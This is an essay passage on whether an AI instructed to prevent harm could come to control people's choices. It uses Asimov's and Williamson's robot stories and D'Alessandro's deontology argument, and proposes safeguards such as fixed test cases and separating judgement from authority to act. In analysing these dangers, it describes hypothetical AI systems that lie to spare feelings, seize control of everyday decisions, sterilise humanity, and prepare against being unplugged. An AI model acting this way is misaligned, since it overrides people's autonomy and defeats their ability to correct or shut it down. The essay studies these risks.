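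| Developers add categories after incidents | Wider | New written rules exist; refusals spread to harmless requests in an experiment |
| Harmful examples become rare in training data | Narrower | One very small network behaved this way |

Several of these causes could operate at once and hide one another's effects. If annotators became stricter while harmful examples became scarcer, a model might refuse about the same share of requests as before, even though the requests themselves were different.

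A developer can retest each new version on a fixed set of old requests, as a school could retest its staff. It can also test a stored copy of an old version on requests that did not exist when that version was trained, whereas a school cannot find out how its staff of twenty years ago would have judged an insult sent by phone. The newer requests would need explanatory notes, because the old version's training would not cover recent slang, but the judges in Alloula's study made good use of such notes. If the two versions still disagreed and no new rule explained why, the developer would have found drift.

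## Could an AI told to prevent harm come to control people's choices?

A chatbot with too broad a definition of harm mostly annoys people, who can close it and look elsewhere. The same definition would matter far more in a system with a standing instruction to prevent harm and the power to act on it. Two science fiction writers explored that possibility in the 1940s.

### Two stories about helpful machines

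In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault gives a robot called Herbie the power to read minds. Herbie must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov introduced that law in this story. He later revised the passage about it. Wikifiction's blog post *Damned Lies and Robotics* (2021) compares the two texts and quotes the 1950 version, in which a robot must also not let anyone come to harm "through inaction".

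Shmoop's study guide *RB-34, aka Herbie* lists hurt feelings and "the blasting of one's hopes" among the things Herbie counts as harm. The robot therefore tells people what they want to hear. It falsely assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague she secretly loves returns her feelings. When she finds out, she is humiliated. She confronts Herbie with a dilemma in which speaking and staying silent would both hurt someone, and the robot breaks down permanently.

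In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers with a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". When Underhill, who sells cruder robots, drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids also claim to have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets.

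Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) recounts that the humanoids later forbid much smaller things, including hobbies, opening doors and shaving. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, they operate on the brains of people who find this protection frustrating, to remove the impulse to rebel. Sledge, the humanoids' inventor, tries to destroy the central brain that controls them. He fails, undergoes the operation and announces that he is happy. Underhill ends the story sitting with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

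Stoddard observes in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle instead of returning to the older theme of hostile ones. The two stories show that machines could follow an instruction to prevent harm, on one reading of it, and still take away people's control of their lives. They cannot show how likely this is, because each author chose the reading and gave the machines whatever abilities the plot required. Schlock Value's reviewer thought some of the humanoids' bans were a stretch, and it is hard to imagine a sensible estimate of risk that would justify the ban on shaving.

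### The argument without the robots

The worry can be set out as five premises:

1. An AI system has an instruction to prevent harm, including harm that would result from its own inaction.
2. Its harm concept has no lower limit.
3. As it removes severe harms, its effort moves to milder ones.
4. Preventing mild harms requires control over people's ordinary choices.
5. Nobody is able to reverse what it does.

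If all five premises are true, people permanently lose control of their ordinary choices. The argument does not require the system to be hostile, to make factual mistakes, or to change its definition of harm. But it needs every premise, so a designer who made any one of them false would answer it.

### Avoiding harm and preventing it

A system required only to avoid causing harm can usually comply by doing nothing. Most language models are closer to such a system than to the humanoids, since they respond to requests and normally take no further action after refusing one. One might therefore hope to block the argument by leaving out the words about inaction.

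D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that an AI built to follow deontological principles may not be safe. Deontology is a family of moral theories based on duties rather than on the total value of the results. Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. But creating a person causes all the pains of that person's life as well as the pleasures. Unless the pleasures outweigh the pains by a very large margin, an AI that applied the principle strictly would conclude that it must never help to create people.

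It might also expect humans to use it for that purpose later, for instance by having it develop technology to settle other galaxies. Its next step would depend on the exact wording of its rule. If the rule required it to minimise its own wrongful acts, it would have a reason to disable humanity now to avoid a far larger wrong in future. If the rule also forbade it to commit any wrong in doing so, it might look for a method it considered permissible, and D'Alessandro thinks non-lethal sterilisation of everyone could conceivably qualify.

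This example assumes an unusual view of procreation and a very capable AI that acts on it without the doubts that would stop a human philosopher. D'Alessandro accepts that such an AI might instead shut itself down or refuse to help, and that people would probably replace a system that kept refusing. Still, his example shows how a rule about an AI's own conduct could give it a reason to control other people's. Leaving out "inaction" makes the argument much weaker, but designers would also have to forbid the system to restrict people as a way of avoiding its own future violations.

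### Small harms and small risks

If harm has no lower limit, a shaving cut counts. Setting a minimum severity would exclude the cut, but it would not settle cases where a severe harm is very unlikely. New Statesman (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a fox and so exposes its passenger to a slight risk of death. Death is as severe as harm gets, but it is unclear whether the car has harmed her.

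D'Alessandro points out that a rule against any act with some chance of causing serious harm would forbid almost everything. Designers therefore also have to set a minimum probability, and any figure they choose will be arbitrary and sometimes clearly too high or too low.

The number of people a system protects also matters. About five people die on Britain's roads for every billion miles that vehicles travel, so a ten-mile drive carries roughly a one in 20 million chance that someone dies. A driver can reasonably ignore that risk, but across the whole country it adds up to about 1,600 deaths a year. A system responsible for everyone could prevent most of them by taking over all the driving. The humanoids' ban on driving therefore follows from adding up many small risks of death, even if only severe harms count. Plenty of people would support such a ban if machines drove much more safely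 than people do.

### What happens when the severe cases run out

Protectors usually deal with the worst cases first, and human protectors seldom get to the mildest ones. Suppose a town faces these preventable harms each year (the figures are invented).

| Harm | Cases | Hours to prevent each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
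| Minor injuries | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Disappointments | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

An agency with 20,000 hours of staff time would prevent the deaths and serious injuries and then stop. A system with 130,000 hours could prevent everything on the same list of harms, and it would spend 77% of its time on disappointments. Because they share a list, their written definitions of harm would be identical.

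Even if there is always one more death to prevent, the last few may be extremely hard to prevent. A system that tried to prevent the most harm per hour would therefore turn to easy, minor cases well before it had dealt with every severe one.

The premise is false for a system whose instructions include a stopping point. An official who must secure "adequate" health can finish her work, and so could a system given an equivalent instruction. Designers would have to define "adequate" and resist raising the standard every time the system met it.

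### Control without prohibition

Many mild harms can be prevented without controlling anyone. The humanoids, for example, could have offered people a safer razor. Other harms can be avoided only if a person decides differently, as when a man marries someone who makes him miserable or takes a job that bores him. Preventing these requires some influence over what he chooses.

That influence need not involve force. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can help or fail people, describes unjustified paternalism, in which a helper promotes its own idea of someone's good instead of hers. Its example is a person who worries about someone's safety and buys a system that monitors her and reports back. If she values privacy more than safety, the system serves the buyer's values rather than her own. Someone with enough control over the information she receives might also lead her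 to choose what he prefers. Herbie did this to Calvin with a lie that led her to make a series of choices, starting with her hair and make-up.

People may also give up control willingly. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* considers a future in which very intelligent machines guide humanity to a better world, and warns that people who entrust themselves to them might give up their autonomy. The humanoids rely on the same willingness when they offer each household a free trial, expecting that most people will then be glad to sign over their property.

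*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even an AI that does what people intend can gradually reduce their control over the world, because its preferred solutions increasingly shape what they choose. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how much control people would lose or how fast. Some of this influence is also unobjectionable. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app lets it choose his route, but he knows it is doing so and can take a different route whenever he likes. Preventing mild harms often requires influencing ordinary choices, and that influence becomes troubling control when the person cannot detect or refuse it.

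### Who could undo it

The argument's conclusion is alarming mainly because of the premise that nobody can reverse the system's decisions. If people could switch the system off, the other four premises would describe an overbearing service.

Williamson built that premise into his story. A single brain controls all the humanoids from a planet 109 light-years away, and by the time Underhill understands them, they already run the police and most local business. Outside fiction, D'Alessandro warns that people would be unable to stop an AI that gained a decisive advantage and used it to lock in a prolonged dystopia. The New Statesman reports a similar concern among experts that a superintelligent system could anticipate an attempt to unplug it and prepare, for example by storing energy.

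People could also lose the ability to stop using an AI system, even if it never resisted them. Suppose a town lets an AI run its policing, transport and hospitals for thirty years. The council may still have the legal right to cancel the contract, but nobody will remember how to do the work.

People who try to prevent harm usually face somebody who can refuse to cooperate, such as a judge, a voter or a finance minister. Whether an AI would too depends on how much power people give it and how quickly. Researchers disagree widely about whether anyone will build an AI that could override all such opposition, so the argument is best read as a warning about what that kind of AI should not be told to do.

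### Three routes to the same place

A system could come to meet all five conditions through concept creep, as its definition of harm drifted, or without it, by starting with too broad a definition or by working down a fixed list.

| Route | What changes over time | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The harm concept | The system classes an old case as harmful that it once classed as harmless |
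| Too broad from the start | What the system can detect or do | It applies the original rule to matters its designers never considered |
| Working down the list | Which harms remain | The average case it deals with becomes milder |

Herbie's makers are astonished to find a robot protecting people's vanity, which makes its behavior look like a case of drift. Asimov Reviews raises the question of whether a robot that could not read minds would have behaved the same way if Calvin had announced aloud that she was suffering from unrequited love. If so, the robots' rule had always covered hurt feelings, and mind reading only supplied new facts. The designers had not noticed how broad the rule was because none of their earlier robots could tell when it applied to feelings.

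Real systems could surprise their designers in the same way. A health assistant told to prevent distress might do little about it while it only answered questions. If its developer later gave it access to a user's messages, heart rate and sleep data, it could detect distress many times a day and might begin to intervene, even though nobody had changed its instructions.

The humanoids are closer to a system that works down a list of harms. Their Prime Directive stays the same, but they extend their protection from traffic accidents to hobbies and finally to sadness. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the result as a world in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. So neither story depends on a widening definition of harm, and preventing concept creep would not have saved the people in either.

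### Losing control as a harm

A good reply is that losing control of one's life is itself a serious harm, and a sound concept of harm would count it. Some power to choose is clearly among Feinberg's welfare interests, since nearly any plan of life requires it. *Beneficent Intelligence* treats interference with a person's control of her body or relationships as a violation in its own right, however much safer it makes her. On this view, the humanoids broke their Prime Directive, because they protected people from minor injuries such as shaving cuts by doing them the much greater harm of taking control of their lives.

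The reply is correct about what a sound concept would include. Whether including it would protect anyone depends on how much weight it gets. Suppose a system could take over up to 100 of Martin's everyday decisions. Each one it takes over spares him 2 points of other harm, such as a bad meal or a wasted afternoon. He would hardly miss a few of them but would be wretched without any, so losing n decisions costs him n²/20 points. The cost of losing the nth decision is

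n²/20 − (n − 1)²/20 = (2n − 1)/20

This is below 2 points for each of the first 20 decisions and above 2 for each later one, so a system that weighed his loss correctly would stop at 20. The table compares that system with two that count the loss but get its size wrong.

| How the system counts the loss | Decisions taken over | Other harm prevented | Actual cost to Martin | Overall effect on him |
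|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 better |
| At a fifth of its true weight | 100 | 200 | 500 | 300 worse |
| As if each decision mattered as little as the first | 100 | 200 | 500 | 300 worse |

An AI told to prevent harm could come to control a person's choices if it judged each decision separately. Nobody is badly harmed by having a machine choose their breakfast, route to work or shirt, so the AI could approve each step and still leave the person with nothing to decide. To avoid this, it would need to consider at every step how much freedom the person had left, and how much that freedom was worth to them in particular.

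It would also have to measure the loss of control itself, not the distress that usually comes with it. After his operation, Sledge says he is happy. If the humanoids' concept of harm included only his unhappiness at being controlled, they could remove the harm by removing the unhappiness, and the operation would count as a success.

Designers could make people's control over their own lives a constraint instead of weighing it against other goals, much as Mill's rule protects adults even when coercion would benefit them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* similarly proposes that researchers treat preserving agency as a separate target. A constraint is harder to erode than a weight, but it also needs careful wording. Nearly everything a powerful system does will narrow somebody's options slightly, so an absolute ban would prevent it from doing almost anything. And if the instruction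 were to minimise the total loss of control in the world, the system might take over one person's life to stop him from dominating five others.

### How each remedy could fail

Most of the proposed safeguards act on only some of the routes.

| Remedy | Drift | Too broad from the start | Working down the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed list with a severity floor | Helps little if the meaning of its words shifts | Helps | Helps |
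| Separate categories for offence and missed benefits | Helps little | Helps | Helps |
| Fixed test cases, scored again at intervals | Reveals it | No help | No help |
| Human approval of any change in definition | Helps once someone notices | No help | No help |
| Keeping judgement of harm apart from authority to act | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

A closed list of harms with a minimum severity would give the system a point at which to stop. The list would still need a minimum probability, and it would not settle cases where every option violates the standard. D'Alessandro's example is a forced choice between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. A rule that prohibits both gives no reason to prefer the thousand deaths, and philosophers have not agreed on a theory that handles such cases well.

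People can also get around a minimum severity for intervention by linking a mild harm to a severe one. Campaigners have argued that offence leads to illness and that bad habits drain the health service, and a very capable system could probably find a chain of causes linking almost any human activity to a death. The minimum would work only if designers limited how long and how uncertain such chains could be.

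An AI could have separate categories for harm, offence and missed benefits, and be allowed only to give advice or offer help in the last two. This follows Feinberg, who wanted the law to treat offence more leniently than harm. But a model may not keep the categories apart just because a document does. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, many pairs of harms and asked which harm in each pair was more severe. A single scale, running from short delays to 100 deaths, ranked the harms in the same order as the model for 98% of the pairs. They studied only one model and forced it to choose, so this does not rule out separate categories, but it suggests that a developer would have to train a model to keep them and then check that it did. Advice can also become control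 if the same system supplies most of what a person knows.

Fixed test cases are the best way to detect drift in a system's definition of harm, as long as the developer compares the system's new verdicts with the original ones. If staff worked out the correct answers afresh each time, their own ideas of harm might have widened too, and the drift could go unnoticed. The developer would also have to keep some cases secret, because a system trained on all of them could keep giving the original answers to those cases while its verdicts on others changed. Even a perfect score would not show that the original definition was narrow enough.

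**Human approval** exposes deliberate changes to the definition of harm, but nobody submits drift for approval, so it works best alongside test cases that reveal drift. As severe cases become rare, approvers may also come to see milder ones as serious, as Levari's students did, and each request to widen the definition a little will look reasonable. If they rely on the system for evidence, they may be no better informed than the scientists who trusted Herbie.

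**Keeping judgement apart from authority** means that the system may classify something as harmful, but someone else decides whether to act. Under the Children Act, for example, social workers can gather evidence of harm but need a court order to place a child in care against the parents' wishes. This is the only remedy in the table that does not depend on getting the definition right. A system with far too broad a definition of harm would produce many unwarranted reports, but people could ignore them.

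Separating the job of warning from the job of acting means that a person may die while a committee considers a correct warning. The separation also tends to weaken with use, because officials who find that the system is nearly always right will stop reading its reports closely and no longer provide a real check. The pressure to let the system act alone will be greatest after an official overrules a warning and someone dies. It will then be hard to defend the separation to an inquiry by pointing to liberties that nobody has yet lost. The separation also offers little protection if the developer uses copies of one model for both jobs, since the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

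### The cost of freezing a definition

Designers might permanently fix a powerful AI's definition of harm to keep it from widening dangerously, but this would also preserve the definition's mistakes. The American psychiatric manual of 1952 treated a soldier's breakdown in combat as a passing reaction and listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. A powerful system that adopted the manual's definitions that year might have missed the cause of symptoms that lasted for decades after a war, and might still be trying to cure gay people. A system built on English criminal law in 2014 would have overlooked coercive control, which became a crime in 2015.

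We have no reason to think that the present generation has finished correcting its ideas. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who must do what ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts. Ants presumably have no concept of pesticide regulations or nature reserves, so their instructions would leave out much of what could help them. Conitzer worries that human concepts may similarly be too limited to guide a far more capable system.

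The analogy also counts against letting such a system improve the definition of harm by itself. Humans who cared for ants according to a superior understanding of the ants' welfare might do things to the colony that no ant would recognise as help. Underhill is in roughly the ants' position when a humanoid tells him that he no longer needs to look after himself.

Defining harm too broadly can be harder to correct than defining it too narrowly. When a definition leaves out a serious harm, people can still respond to that harm. Campaigners opened a refuge for battered women in west London in 1971, decades before Parliament legislated against coercive control, and their work helped to change the law. But when a system with irreversible power counts too much as harm, nobody may be left in a position to object. D'Alessandro similarly argues for putting safety ahead of moral ideals because people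 can usually undo a safety measure but cannot undo an extreme harm.

This favours a narrow and stable definition for powerful systems, and more freedom to revise for systems that people can easily ignore or replace. But a narrow definition can leave people without protection. Refuges reached only some of the women who needed them, and others lived under a husband's control for years because the law did not recognise what he was doing. The case for freezing the definition also depends on refuges, campaigners and courts surviving. If people relied on one system for protection and let everything else close, they would have no remedy for harms its definition left out.

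One compromise is to change the definition only at scheduled public reviews. But reviews can also widen a definition, and Ofcom's first review of content harmful to children recommended only additions. Reviewers could counter this by letting each addition lapse after a few years unless someone made the case for it again, though some worthwhile protections would probably be lost through neglect.
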